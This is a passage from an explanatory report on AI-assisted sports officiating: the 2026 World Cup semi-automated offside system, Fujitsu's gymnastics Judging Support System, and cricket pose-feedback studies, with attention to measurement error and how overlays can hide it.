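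The 2026 system also sends an audio alert straight to the assistant referee when a player is more than 10 centimetres offside. Complete Sports' *FIFA to use new VAR technology at 2026 World Cup* (2026) reports that earlier versions required 50 centimetres, and that assistants may keep the flag down if they suspect a malfunction. This AI call comes with no overlay, so the assistant can compare it only with a live view of the play, which might reveal an alert for the wrong player but not an error of a few centimetres.

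The 10-centimetre limit applies only to the assistant's alerts. A player who is three centimetres offside is still offside, but the assistant gets no alert, and the video officials deal with the case afterwards.

### Ten students and a motion-capture laboratory

Few researchers have tested whether on-screen lines help people judge offside better. Soltani (2022) did so at the University of Bath in *Is perception of VAR outcome biomechanically accurate?*, using an independent record of the right answers to check people's judgments.

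Soltani staged passes in a laboratory, with a receiver who stood next to an opponent. Motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the players and the ball to record their positions in three dimensions, while ordinary video cameras filmed from several angles. Ten college students watched the clips, some as plain replay and some with guiding lines. For each clip, they picked the moment of the kick and said whether the receiver was offside.

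On average, the students judged that the ball was kicked 132 milliseconds later than the motion-capture system recorded. They judged offside correctly more often when the lines were present, and also when the camera was level with the players or behind the goal. Soltani explains in The Conversation's *I used motion capture technology* that, from a camera at 45 degrees, an attacker to the left of a defender could seem closer to the goal line than he was, and an attacker to the right could seem level when he was offside.

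This is rare direct evidence in favour of an overlay. People looked at sporting action with and without the graphics, and Soltani compared their answers with measurements instead of another referee's opinion. The benefit also makes sense, because viewers find it hard to judge from a slanted picture which of two players is nearer a distant goal line, and a correctly drawn line largely solves that problem.

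The experiment was small, though, and the students were not trained replay officials. They also had no AI call to accept or reject. Soltani's abstract does not give the size of the benefit from lines. Neither the abstract nor the article describes a condition with misplaced lines, which would be needed to show whether viewers notice when a line is wrong.

The staging may also have favoured the lines. When a receiver stands beside an opponent, their relative position barely changes in 132 milliseconds, so even a student who chose a late frame could get the offside answer right. In a match the two players are often running in opposite directions, so a line on a late frame precisely marks positions they reached after the ball was played.

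### From milliseconds to centimetres

The distance error is the speed at which the two players are separating, multiplied by the timing error. An attacker running towards goal at 5 metres per second and a defender stepping out at 2 separate at 7 metres per second:

| Timing error | Length | Change in the gap between the players |
|---|---|---|
| One interval of the ball sensor | 2 ms | 1.4 cm |
| One camera frame at 50 per second | 20 ms | 14 cm |
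| Average lateness of Soltani's students | 132 ms | About 92 cm |

An operator who always chose the nearest frame would be at most half a frame out, or 7 centimetres. The students' average error was 132 milliseconds, so some of their errors were larger. That average is about four frames of video at 30 frames per second, which Soltani describes as a common rate, so the gaps between frames cannot explain all of it. Blur probably played a part. In the University of Bath's account of the work, Soltani says that viewers had to judge for themselves where blurred players had been.

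A late frame shows an attacker running through on goal further forward than at the kick, which can make an onside attacker look offside. It can also make an attacker coming back from an offside position look onside. If the attacker and defender run the same way at the same speed, the timing error doesn't affect the call.

These sums show why the ball sensor matters so much. At 7 metres per second, a gap of 10 centimetres opens in about 14 milliseconds, so with camera timing alone, an error of one frame could trigger a false alert to the assistant. Herald Business (2026) suggests that the new system can deal with differences as small as one millimetre. The same arithmetic casts doubt on this, because the players in this example separate by that much in 0.14 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of the interval between two sensor readings.

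### What a clean edge leaves out

A guiding line looks just as exact on the frame where the ball is played as on a later one. A viewer who sees a small gap between two lines naturally takes it as the result, even though the gap may be smaller than the possible error in either line.

A digital player hides more than guiding lines do, because the software fits a solid figure, with a definite toe, kneecap and shoulder, around a set of estimated points. Scanning each player beforehand should make that figure a better fit. Arise News' *FIFA Will Scan 2026 World Cup Players To Create AI-Powered Offside Avatars* quotes FIFA's aim of capturing "highly accurate body-part dimensions" in a one-second scan. A scan can measure the length of a player's foot, but the cameras still have to work out where the foot was and which way it pointed. If the foot points diagonally across the pitch and the software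 gets its direction wrong by 10 degrees, the animation will show a sharp boot whose tip, 20 centimetres from the ankle, is between two and three centimetres too close to the goal line or too far from it.

Small errors in locating the players' body parts add up. In an invented example, the software locates the attacker's toe and the defender's knee with a typical error of 2 centimetres each, and the timing is perfect. The typical error in the gap between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 centimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and all true positions near the line are equally likely, a measured offside of 1 centimetre is right only about 64% of the time. At 5 centimetres that rises to about 96%, but the two animations would look equally certain.

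### Thicker lines, and the edge of a tolerance zone

Soltani proposes replacing VAR's one-pixel lines with thicker ones that represent the zone of uncertainty, and treating the attacker as onside when the lines overlap. The thicker lines would show viewers that the measurement is approximate, while the overlap rule would change the decision itself by giving the attacker the benefit of the doubt.

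In August 2022, Marcus Rashford's goal for Manchester United against Liverpool stood after a very tight offside check. Dale Johnson of ESPN, in a note included in Stuff's *I used motion capture technology* (2022), explained that the goal was allowed only because of the Premier League's tolerance level and would have been offside in 2020–21. Viewers saw a single green line, which showed the result but not how far forward Rashford was or how much tolerance the league had allowed.

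The usual reply to a tolerance zone is that it has an edge of its own. If the zone is 5 centimetres wide, someone will eventually measure a player at 5.1, and the argument will start again. With the same typical error of 2.8 centimetres, the chance of an offside decision changes as follows:

| True position of the attacker | No zone | Zone of 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm onside | 4% | Under 0.1% |
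| Level, and so onside | 50% | 4% |
| 5 cm offside | 96% | 50% |
| 10 cm offside | Almost 100% | 96% |

The reply is right that about as many calls could go either way as before, since the zone only moves them by 5 centimetres. But the zone does change who suffers from the errors. It cuts the share of exactly level attackers who would wrongly lose a goal from half to about one in 25, while letting many who were slightly offside keep theirs. A sport can reasonably prefer that exchange, especially if it wants more goals, but it should present the zone as a choice about which mistakes to accept. A better camera would justify a narrower zone, but the zone would still have an edge.

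Another option is to let the original decision stand inside the zone, much as cricket does with margins of error in ball tracking. The assistant referee's judgement would then decide the closest calls again. However, this creates two edges, one on each side of the line, and works only if the assistant first made an independent decision.

### The scanned players of 2026

FIFA scanned all 1,248 players at the 2026 World Cup to create digital avatars, with Lenovo as its technology partner. FIFA's *New innovations developed with Technology Partner Lenovo shine* (2026) reports that the avatars improve player tracking during offside checks and that their photographic detail makes the replays "more realistic and easier to understand". Johannes Holzmüller, FIFA's director of innovation, gave a modest example of how the replays are easier to understand in FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable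 referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026), saying that viewers can tell at once which players are involved.

Recognisable avatars help viewers tell players apart, which was hard with the grey figures of earlier animations. But a viewer who recognises Lionel Messi's face on an avatar still can't tell from it whether his shoulder is in the right place. The photographic detail comes from a scan and the position comes from the match cameras, so a very realistic avatar can still be poorly positioned.

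VARs could also use the tracking data to check whether an offside attacker had blocked the goalkeeper's view of the ball. FIFA used sixteen cameras in each stadium to rebuild the match in 3D, and a VAR could view the scene from the goalkeeper's position. Errors in this reconstruction matter more than errors in an animation made after the decision, because the VAR uses the reconstruction as evidence. If the ball is 20 metres from the goalkeeper and the attacker is 2 metres from the goalkeeper, misplacing the goalkeeper's eyes by 5 centimetres moves the line of sight by 4.5 centimetres where it passes the attacker, which could decide whether a shoulder seems to cover part of the ball.

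The first dispute came when Qatar played Switzerland on 13 June. Switzerland's Remo Freuler won a penalty, and many viewers thought he had been offside. BBC News' *Was this offside?* (2026) reports that no avatar replay appeared. More than four hours later, FIFA announced that "a brief technical outage" had stopped the system from generating it. FIFA said that the VAR's own lines had shown no offside in either of the two relevant situations. It also released two still images, which BBC News found unconvincing. Gary Neville, a former England defender and television pundit, compared the withholding of evidence to a dictatorship.

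According to FIFA, the failure affected the public explanation but not the check itself. Losing the graphic was still awkward, because FIFA had been quick to show avatars for offsides that nobody disputed, and this was a close call that seems to have been under the 10-centimetre limit. The incident also shows how soon viewers come to treat an expected overlay as part of the proof. They took its absence as a sign that something was wrong with the decision, even though the overlay had never been part of the check.

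BBC News reports that semi-automated systems can have trouble when players are close together or when there is ticker tape on the pitch. Domestic leagues then go back to drawing lines by hand. When a system fails outright, everyone knows to use another method, but if it confused two players' legs without flagging an error, it might still produce a convincing animation.

### A touch that nobody could see

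Croatia's dispute with FIFA was about the moment at which offside was judged and had little to do with the digital players. In the round of 32, Joško Gvardiol scored an apparent late equaliser against Portugal, but it did not count because his teammate Mario Pašalić had been offside. Fox Sports' *Why VAR Denied Croatia's Late Equalizer In Portugal World Cup Win* explains that the ball reached Pašalić off a Portuguese defender, which would have left him onside, but the review found that Croatia's Igor Matanović had flicked it just before it reached that defender. Pašalić was offside at the moment of the flick.

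Matanović's touch was invisible on replay, according to AsiaOne's *What to know about new rules and technology* (2026). The evidence was a spike in the ball sensor's data, which broadcasters showed as a "heartbeat" graphic. FIFA said the data had "proven" that he made contact, in a statement quoted in Croatia Week's *FIFA explains why Croatia’s late equaliser against Portugal was disallowed*.

A spike alone shows only that something disturbed the ball at a particular instant. To identify who touched it, officials have to combine the sensor data with player tracking, as STV News describes. A spectator who sees only the heartbeat has to trust that officials matched the touch to the right player. The VAR can check whether the spike came as the ball passed Matanović's head, but has little else to compare the spike with when the replay shows no touch.

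The same sensor can also show that a goal should stand. On-pitch officials gave offside against a Swedish attack, and the decision looked credible. *How a chip in the ball allowed World Cup's fastest-ever goal* reports that the sensor detected a slight touch by Alexander Isak, which started a new phase of play and made the goal legal. Both cases suggest that ball data can supply a fact that video misses. They do not show how often a spike is false or belongs to the wrong player, because neither case had other evidence of the touch.

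### FIFA's defence and its critics

FIFA mainly argues that better data helps officials decide faster and more accurately. Holzmüller adds that immediate flags reduce the risk of injury, since players no longer have to finish a move that will not count. Pierluigi Collina, the former World Cup final referee who runs FIFA's refereeing, has long rejected the idea that machines make the decision. When people called the system "robot offside" in 2022, he replied in Inside World Football's *An animated Collina gets everyone onside with SAOT test* that officials were still responsible and the technology only supported them.

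Collina has also explained why offside is harder to present than a goal-line decision. Goal-line technology monitors one fixed line and gives the final answer itself. Collina pointed out in FourFourTwo's *FIFA referees’ chief Pierluigi Collina calls for more use of pitchside monitor* that offside can happen anywhere across 55 to 60 metres. The cameras have to locate two moving bodies and a moving line, and a person then has to confirm the result.

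During the 2026 tournament, Collina defended the officials' honesty in FIFA's *We are not influenced by anyone* (2026) and said that FIFA was happy overall. In an interview for Day's *Unfortunately, humans don't trust humans* (2026), he argued that VAR had doubled the emotion of a goal instead of reducing it. These statements answer charges that officials are biased and that VAR spoils the game. They don't address Soltani's objection about timing and resolution, because an honest official can still confirm a wrong measurement.

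Legal critics have focused on who makes the decision. On 26 June, a stoppage-time goal by Shoja Khalilzadeh against Egypt would have secured Iran a place in the knockout stage, as The Peninsula's *Iran have certain World Cup last-32 place snatched away* (2026) reports. The referee disallowed it for offside after a VAR review. Anisi, a law lecturer, accepts in *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup* that the system is more accurate than the human eye, but argues that a referee who can formally override it may have little real power to do so when an avatar is on the stadium screens and a worldwide audience is watching. A court looking for bad faith or arbitrariness would then find an algorithm capable of neither and officials who merely passed on its result.

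Some details of Anisi's argument need correcting. Anisi mistakes the 10-centimetre alert limit for the system's precision and says that alerts go to the referee, whereas BBC News reports that they go to an assistant. The direct alert also cannot have settled the Iranian goal, because the decision came from a VAR review involving people. The concern about overriding still holds. *看得更清楚的AI，为何没能终结世界杯判罚争议* (赵, 2026) reports that Ma Ning, who refereed at the tournament, said in a livestream after returning to China that VARs only make suggestions and that referees are free to ignore them. But officials can make little use of that freedom on a tight offside unless they have some evidence against the measurement.

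Anisi wants outsiders to be able to examine how the system reaches its decisions, and an animation does not allow that. Published accuracy figures don't help much either. 赵 mentions a reported accuracy of 98.7% for offside. If 95 in 100 offside calls are obvious and the system gets all of them right, it could score 98.7% while getting only 74% of the rest right.

### What acceptance cannot tell us

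Technology was central to every major controversy at the World Cup, according to Reuters in Channel Africa's *FIFA’s embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup*, although FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, had expected new technology to end arguments about refereeing. Supporters in England were already unhappy with VAR before the tournament. 赵 cites an early 2026 survey of about 8,000 people by England's national supporters' association, in which 90% thought VAR had damaged the experience of watching and 75% wanted to abolish it.

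The survey covered VAR in general, including delays and lost celebrations, so it provides little evidence about offside graphics. A quick, lifelike animation might well make offside decisions more popular whether or not they were right, because the same data produce both the call and the picture. FIFA could also have been entirely right about Freuler and still have failed to convince anybody. None of the disputes in 2026 established that the system had measured an offside wrongly. Checking whether it had would take an independent record of the same moment, like the one Soltani had in the laboratory.

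Whether a VAR can detect a wrong measurement depends on the type of error. A kick point that is one frame late should often be visible on video, because a pass at 20 metres per second has already moved 40 centimetres from the foot. A line on the wrong defender, or on an arm, should be easy to catch too. But in a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 40 metres of pitch, two centimetres is about one pixel, so even a careful VAR would not see that a knee was two centimetres out of place.

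Researchers could test this with recorded passes and motion capture. They would leave some of the software's measurements unchanged, move the kick point by one or two frames in others, and shift the line by 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in the rest. Trained VARs would check each call using the raw video with a thin line, a thick line, or a digital player beside it. Researchers would then count how many altered calls the VARs rejected under each display, and how many correct ones they rejected by mistake. FIFA already has the tracking data, avatars and officials for this test, though it would have to stage the passes to know the right answers.

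## Gymnastics and cricket training: body skeletons and joint angles

Gymnastics rules depend on body shapes, such as how wide a split is or how straight the body stays in a somersault. Judging them requires measuring an athlete's whole body at many instants, which is more than an offside system does when it locates two players at a single moment. The best-known system for this is the Judging Support System (JSS), which the Japanese company Fujitsu has been developing since 2017 with the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), now known as World Gymnastics.

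A gymnast's score has two main parts. The difficulty score adds up the values of the skills that judges recognise, and the execution score starts at 10 and loses points for faults. A wrong angle can affect either score. It might lead to a deduction of a tenth of a point for a bent knee, or to a difficult skill being counted as an easier one.

### From cameras to a named skill

The early JSS scanned the gymnast with lasers at about two million points a second, according to Mazurova, Standaert and colleagues in *Paradoxical Tensions Related to AI-powered Evaluation Systems in Competitive Sports*. It measured the distance to each point and estimated where the joints were from the resulting shape. NDTV reported that the system made its competition debut at the 2019 world championships, where organisers asked all 527 athletes to consent to body scans that would help improve its accuracy.

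Fujitsu (2023) later replaced the lasers with cameras and extended the system to all ten men's and women's apparatuses. On the balance beam it uses four synchronised cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second. The software finds the gymnast in each picture, estimates where the joints are, and combines the views into a 3D skeleton, much as the offside system does with footballers. Fujitsu also generates artificial training images with varied lighting and colours of seating and equipment, so that the software can work in an unfamiliar arena.

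The raw skeleton shakes because the estimate for each joint is slightly wrong in a different way in every frame. Fujitsu calls this jitter and reduces it with a correction algorithm. *体操競技におけるJudging Support Systemの開発と展開* (Asayama, Masui and colleagues, 2024) lists this skeleton correction among the system's four main features, along with tracking, training data generation and skill recognition. To recognize a skill, the software examines a sequence of poses rather than a single one, since a gymnast in mid-split could be performing any of several leaps.

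Matching a movement to the scoring code also requires rules written in numbers. The code has traditionally used words such as "straight" and "slightly bent", which judges interpret differently, so Fujitsu and the FIG have been working on a more exact version. "Straight" could mean exactly 180°, or anything from 179° to 181°. People have to choose the definition, and even a system that measures perfectly will give unexpected results if that definition is stricter than the one judges have been using.

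### Who decides the score

Officially, human judges make the decisions, with the JSS as an aid. According to Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG*, it gives judges 360-degree 3D graphics, so they can view a position from angles that no judge can see from their seat. They can also read joint angles and distances.

In the system's early years, judges mainly described using it for inquiries, in which a coach appeals against a difficulty score. One judge told Mazurova and colleagues about appeals on the rings where judges had ruled against the gymnast by eye, but the 3D view showed only a very small difference in the angle, so officials accepted the appeal. Coaches cannot appeal against execution scores, and judges do not explain their deductions.

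The system became controversial at the world championships in Rotterdam in October 2026. In the post *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary*, McCharles (2026), a career gymnastics coach who supports the project, complains that judges unfairly downgraded some layout (straight body) and pike (bent at the hips) positions that other panels had accepted only weeks earlier. McCharles assumes that the JSS was responsible. Another post on the same site, *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), mentions Ellie Black and Carlos Yulo, who had expected credit for vaulting as they normally do. It asks whether the federation should change how much of the flight a gymnast must spend in the required position, since everyone has to bend their knees to land.

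Nobody has shown that the JSS caused these downgrades. Judges may also have received stricter instructions. If the system did cause them, it may have measured the vaults correctly and revealed that judges had been applying a rule generously for years. Gymnasts could still reasonably object to learning this at a world championship.

It is unclear how often judges in Rotterdam looked at the JSS before settling a score, and this matters more than the system's official status. A panel that opens the 3D view for a few appeals is using it as extra evidence, but if it sees a measurement for every vault and never departs from it, the system's measurements in effect determine the score. *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran international judge, left Rotterdam concerned about how officials had used the system and sent the federation's decision-makers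 a long list of problems and possible improvements.

Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026) reports that the federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, hopes to bring AI into judging at the 2028 Olympics. Rothwell's *Lessons From Rotterdam* (2026) refers to his "no judges" dream.

### Forty-six difficult leaps

Fujitsu advertises high accuracy, but its 2023 announcement doesn't state the error in degrees or centimetres. *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam* (Ishikawa, Yasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public comparison with human judges. It examines the switch leap to ring position, in which the gymnast swings one leg forward and then back into a split, arches her back, and lifts her rear foot to head height.

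Four student gymnasts performed the leap 110 times in front of the JSS cameras. A coach with a judging qualification picked out 46 borderline attempts, and five other certified judges watched each of these once, without replay or slow motion. They did not see the JSS results. The table combines the counts that Ishikawa and colleagues report:

| Judges who recognised the leap | Number of leaps | Recognised by the JSS |
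|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 5 |
| Four | 7 | 7 |
| Three | 4 | 3 |
| Two | 8 | 4 |
| One | 9 | 2 |
| None | 12 | 3 |

The JSS recognised 24 of the 46 leaps (52%), while the average judge recognised 41%. It agreed with the majority of the panel on 35 of the 46. On these hard cases, the JSS agreed with an individual judge 69% of the time on average, about as often as two judges agreed with each other (70%).

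That is respectable, but it doesn't establish which of them was right. The only measurements of the leaps came from the JSS itself, with no motion-capture laboratory to check them against like the one Soltani had for offside. The results also cover only one skill, four gymnasts, and attempts chosen for being difficult to judge, so they provide little evidence about the system's accuracy over a whole competition.

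This experiment also did not test whether seeing the skeleton helps judges. Ishikawa and colleagues note that earlier research on the JSS had only explored people's perceptions of it, and no published experiment appears to compare judges' scores with and without the skeleton. These 46 clips would be a good starting point for such an experiment if researchers could add an independent record of each leap.

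### Measurements that do not explain the decision

The JSS terminal can display the split angle, the arch of the back, the bend of the rear knee, and the heights of the rear foot and knee. A judge might reasonably expect these numbers to explain why the system recognised a leap. Two of the leaps suggest that they don't always do so:

| | Leap 24 | Leap 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Split angle | 176° | 187° |
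| Arch angle | 140° | 137° |
| Rear toe relative to top of head | 4 cm below | 3 cm below |
| Rear knee relative to hip | 9 cm below | 1 cm above |
| Judges who recognised it | None | All five |
| JSS decision | Recognised | Not recognised |

The rules require the rear leg to reach at least the height of the top of the head, so on these measurements neither leap qualified. Yet the JSS recognised the leap with the lower foot and the narrower split. Leap 24 had slightly more arch, but the JSS recognised another leap with an arch of only 131°, so arch alone cannot explain the decision. The decision rule is proprietary and may combine several measurements or allow some tolerance.

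A judge reviewing leap 38 would see "3 cm below" and probably find the rejection convincing. The display would not show that the system had passed another leap with the foot a centimetre lower. The measurements may be accurate and still mislead the judge about how the system decided, which is the same faithfulness problem that arises when explanations use colours.

Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that human judges respond more to the whole shape. In four of the five leaps that everyone and the JSS recognised, the gymnast's arms were behind her head, which may have made the arch look more complete. The rules for this leap do not mention arm position, and the JSS calculates the arch without using the arms. Any influence of the arms could be a bias that the skeleton helps to remove, or part of what gymnastics experts mean by a good ring position. The experiment cannot show which, because Ishikawa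 and colleagues observed the arms only informally.

### Two centimetres at the knee

Ishikawa and colleagues give a minimum split of 170° for this leap, based on the FIG's rules for 2025–2028. A leap that doesn't meet the requirements drops from an E skill, worth 0.5 points, to a C skill, worth 0.3.

The split angle is the angle between the two thighs. The gymnasts in the study were about 151 centimetres tall, so their thighs would have been roughly 37 centimetres long. Suppose a gymnast reaches a true split of 172° but the software places one knee 2 centimetres too low. The error in the angle is:

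arctan(2 / 37) ≈ 3.1°

The JSS would measure 168.9°, and the gymnast could lose 0.2 points for a leap that met the requirement. An error in the position of the hips has twice the effect because it changes the direction of both thighs. Placing the hips 1 centimetre too high would also give about 168.9°. Errors in the opposite direction could give another gymnast credit for meeting the requirement with a split of only 168°.

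The camera speed adds a smaller error. At 30 pictures a second, the widest moment of the split can fall up to one-sixtieth of a second from the nearest picture. If the legs open and close smoothly and stay within 10° of their widest position for a tenth of a second, the nearest picture could show an angle about 1.1° too small. This error always counts against the gymnast unless the software estimates the movement between pictures. Together with a knee placed 1 centimetre too low, it would reduce the measured angle of the same 172° split to about 169.3°.

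Such close cases are common among disputed leaps. Of the 18 leaps Ishikawa and colleagues list measurements for, eight had a split within 5° of the minimum. If the display showed "169°, probably between 166° and 172°", the judges would know, as with the thicker offside lines, that the measurement could not establish whether the split reached the minimum.

If the skeleton is drawn over the video, a judge might notice that its knee is 2 centimetres out of place. But the real joint is hidden inside a knee several times wider than that, so a point near the middle will look right. If the skeleton is shown as a separate 3D figure, the judge has no real leg to compare it with.

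### Why a wrong skeleton can look right

Larger errors happen when the cameras cannot see a joint. The gymnast's body, a bar or a pommel can hide an elbow, for example. The software then has to infer the joint's position from the other joints, the frames before and after, and what it has learned about human bodies.

Limb length helps with this but may not be enough. Suppose only one camera can see a knee, and a 37-centimetre thigh appears 35 centimetres long because it points partly towards or away from the camera. The knee must then be √(37² − 35²) = 12 centimetres nearer to the camera than the hip or 12 centimetres farther away, but the picture alone doesn't show which. Skeletons drawn with the knee in either position have a thigh of the right length and may look natural, though the two knee positions are 24 centimetres apart.

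Correcting jitter can also erase real faults. Suppose the software measures a gymnast's knee at 176°, 158° and 175° in three successive frames. Replacing the middle value with something near 175° improves the measurement if 158° was a tracking error, but if the knee really did bend briefly, it removes a fault that the judges should have penalised. Fujitsu's algorithm is more sophisticated, but any method that favours smooth, familiar movement can make the same kind of mistake.

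The correction also removes a visible warning of error. When a skeleton's elbow jumps about, even a reviewer who knows nothing about the software can see that it is tracking the elbow poorly. After correction, the elbow moves smoothly whether several cameras captured it clearly or the software inferred its position. The correction probably makes the average skeleton more accurate but inaccurate ones harder to spot. Fujitsu could keep the gain in accuracy and make errors easier to spot by drawing inferred joints as hollow circles, or by letting judges switch to the uncorrected skeleton.

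Some errors would produce no jitter. If the software always places the hips slightly too high on a certain body type, every skeleton of a gymnast with that body type will be steady and wrong in the same direction. Reviewing the routine from another angle would not reveal the error, because every view uses the same joint positions.

A skeleton also has difficulty with curves, since it joins points with straight lines. McCharles reports that the 2026 software cannot analyse curved lines of the body. If a gymnast's body in a layout curves evenly through a total of 40° from shoulders to ankles, a skeleton with points only at the shoulders, hips and ankles, with the hips halfway along, would show an angle of 160° at the hips. It would show the same angle for a gymnast with a straight back and straight legs who was bending 20° at the hips, although a judge can easily tell these positions apart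 on video. The JSS does measure some bending of the chest and neck, so its skeleton is more detailed, but a limited number of points will always lose part of a curve.

### What judges, gymnasts and coaches expected

Mazurova and colleagues interviewed 52 people between May 2019 and March 2021: 20 international judges, 11 gymnasts, eight coaches, seven fans, and six people from national federations, the FIG and Fujitsu. For *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed nine more people, including judges, coaches, gymnasts and a press manager.

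The main hope was for fairer scores, since a computer should not get tired or be influenced by a gymnast's fame. Judges can work 10 to 14 hours a day at a championship, and several admitted that their concentration varied. Gymnasts believed that the same routine scored higher in the evening than in the morning. Others mentioned judges who favour their own country, or who deduct points for a mistake they remember from training even when the gymnast doesn't repeat it in competition.

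Gymnasts also wanted explanations. One complained that judges never say exactly what a deduction was for, and judges agreed that a system that showed its measurements would help athletes train. This may be the best reason to show a skeleton, even if it does not improve judging. An angle gives a gymnast something more specific to work on or dispute than a score alone.

Some people feared that the system would be too accurate. One judge worried that it would require "too much perfection", rejecting a position at 44.9° that a human judge might accept even though the rules require 45°. A coach suggested that the system could allow a margin of perhaps 10°, but recognized that this would weaken the case for using a computer. A system can measure precisely and still allow a margin, as the offside tolerance zone shows, but the federation would have to announce the margin before the competition.

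Others feared that the system would be accurate for some gymnasts and not for others. One judge pointed out that if it put the joints in the wrong place on certain body types, it would repeat the error every time. Another interviewee had heard that it tracked very small gymnasts and people with darker skin poorly. This was hearsay about the laser version, but Fujitsu could address the concern for the current version by publishing error rates for different groups.

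Most of the nine people whom Allen and colleagues interviewed had other worries:

| Concern | People who raised it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Computers can judge only part of the sport | 6 |
| Gymnasts would lose their individual style | 5 |
| The software could crash during a competition | 5 |
| The sport could lose its judges | 5 |
| The system might be inaccurate | 2 |

One of them thought coaches might teach a movement in a particular way because the computer "picks it up better". Judges also told Mazurova and colleagues that the chance to work at an Olympics motivates people to spend years learning the job and then teach it at home. If computers took over top competitions, federations could eventually run short of people able to tell when the computer was wrong.

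These interviews record well what people expected of a system that many of them knew little about. But they took place before the change to cameras, and we cannot tell from opinions about a skeleton whether a judge would reject an inaccurate one. Experience might help, since earlier research cited in *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* found that international gymnastics judges noticed errors better than national judges and novices did. Those were gymnasts' errors, though, and even a judge who is excellent at spotting errors such as a bent knee may have had no practice at spotting a misplaced joint in a skeleton.

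### Cricket feedback for beginners and experts

Unlike judges, coaches who use pose overlays have time to replay a movement, ask the athlete about it and try again, and a wrong first reading doesn't affect who wins a medal. Fujitsu already offers the JSS to gymnastics federations for training. Three June 2025 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology examined how software might explain a cricket batter's technique.

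*Generating Expertise-Specific Explanations in Cricket Pose Estimation* (Kumar, 2025) describes feedback designed for three levels of experience, all on the same frame of a cover drive, an attacking stroke that batters play off the front foot. The software located 33 points on the batter's body, compared the relevant joint angles with ideal values, and circled the worst joints in red. The beginner's version added short instructions such as "straighten your back elbow slightly". The intermediate version added the ideal pose and angles. The expert version had a dashboard that also showed how much each body part had influenced the AI model.

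Seventeen people interested in cricket rated nine examples, which showed each of the three versions with one, five and about ten points to improve. Participants generally preferred the version for their own level. The amount of advice mattered more to beginners than its style, and they found a technical display with one correction more useful than a simple display with several. Experts wanted as much detail as possible and did not feel overloaded by it. A federation might similarly show trainee referees one highlighted joint and experienced officials the full set of measurements.

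However, a coach who reads the expert dashboard's influence score as a list of priorities could end up correcting the wrong thing, because a joint can strongly influence the AI model without being important to the batter. For example, the elbow might best help the software distinguish one stroke from another, while the player's real problem is the position of the front foot.

Vitner (2025), in *Presenting XAI-generated Explanations Of Cricket Shots*, asked 12 people to rate four ways of presenting feedback: text, a side-by-side comparison with an ideal pose, a table of measurements, and a picture with coloured joints and a short written summary. Vitner also asked which they would use when learning cricket, allowing more than one choice. Eleven chose the picture with coloured joints, six the comparison, five the text, and none the table.

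The table did best on one question, however. Participants had to say how far they agreed that each format showed them how accurate the AI model was:

| Format | Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | Shows how accurate the AI is, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured joints and text | 3.95 | 3.08 |
| Text | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Comparison with ideal pose | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| Table of measurements | 2.54 | 3.75 |

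The table listed each measured angle or position beside its acceptable range, so a reader could at least see what the software had compared. The study had only 12 people, so the differences in the last column may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that a federation choosing the most popular overlay might reject the one that gave reviewers the most to check.

Vitner then added interactive features, such as joints that revealed their explanation when clicked. Average trust rose from about 3.18 to 3.33 out of 5, while satisfaction hardly changed. Vitner reports the small rise in trust as statistically significant (p = 0.018), but this p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.036. The test also treats 48 ratings from 12 people as if they were independent.

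Vitner had written all the explanations by hand, without an AI model. The clickable version was therefore no more accurate than the static one, yet people trusted it slightly more. If the effect is real, the same could happen with a referee's screen. Rotating a skeleton or tapping a joint may feel like checking the AI call, even when it reveals nothing that could expose a mistake.

Both theses measured opinions, but neither measured whether anyone's batting improved or whether people noticed a joint in the wrong place. Participants in Kumar's study reported their own level of expertise. With 17 people in three groups, a few unusual answers could have changed the results.

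The participants also could not easily check the ideal pose, which Vitner took from a single frame of an online tutorial. One of Kumar's participants objected that there are many ways to play a cover drive. The same objection applies to any overlay that colours a joint red for differing from a model player. The software might locate the elbow perfectly and still give bad advice to someone whose build or technique calls for a different angle.

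### Explaining where the software put a joint

The skeleton shows where the software estimates the joints to be, but not why. Semov (2025), in *Adapting Explainable AI methods for multi-target tasks*, explains why those reasons are hard to show. Most explanation methods, including the Grad-CAM heatmaps in the taekwondo system, explain one output at a time, such as "valid head kick". A pose model produces dozens of connected outputs. If a wrist is hidden, the model may estimate its position from the elbow and shoulder, so a heatmap for the wrist alone could miss most of the reason. Separate heatmaps for 33 joints would be more complete, but too much for a coach to take in.

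Semov instead compared the probability maps that a pose model produces for each joint, which show how likely the joint is to be at each point in the picture. Semov treated a large overlap between two maps as a sign that the model connected those joints. The overlap may be partly due to how close the joints are. A batter's hands are close together on the bat, so the maps for the two wrists will overlap even if the model finds each wrist independently. A better test would be to cover one wrist and check whether the model's estimate of the other moves.

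The probability maps could still improve an overlay. A map shows a sharp peak when the probability is concentrated on one position and a broad patch when it is spread over many. Software normally draws the same dot for both. Drawing a larger circle for an uncertain joint would show coaches and judges some of the uncertainty that a clean skeleton hides, although a sharp peak can also be in the wrong place.

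No larger experiment appears to have tested whether coaches notice faulty pose feedback. One with coaches would be easier to run than one with Olympic judges, because there are more coaches and they can take part at their own clubs. As in the test suggested for offside, researchers could move a knee or elbow in some of the skeletons and count how often coaches then correct a fault that the player does not have.

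## Cricket and tennis: ball-path graphics and edge traces

A ball should be easier to track than a gymnast, since it has no joints and its flight follows fairly simple physics. Tennis and cricket have used ball tracking for many years, and both sports allow officials' calls to be overturned based on it. Cricket umpires also use a sound trace, a graphic that can show whether the ball touched the bat. The rules largely determine how the umpire uses a ball path, but the umpire has to interpret a sound trace.

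### From camera views to a bounce mark

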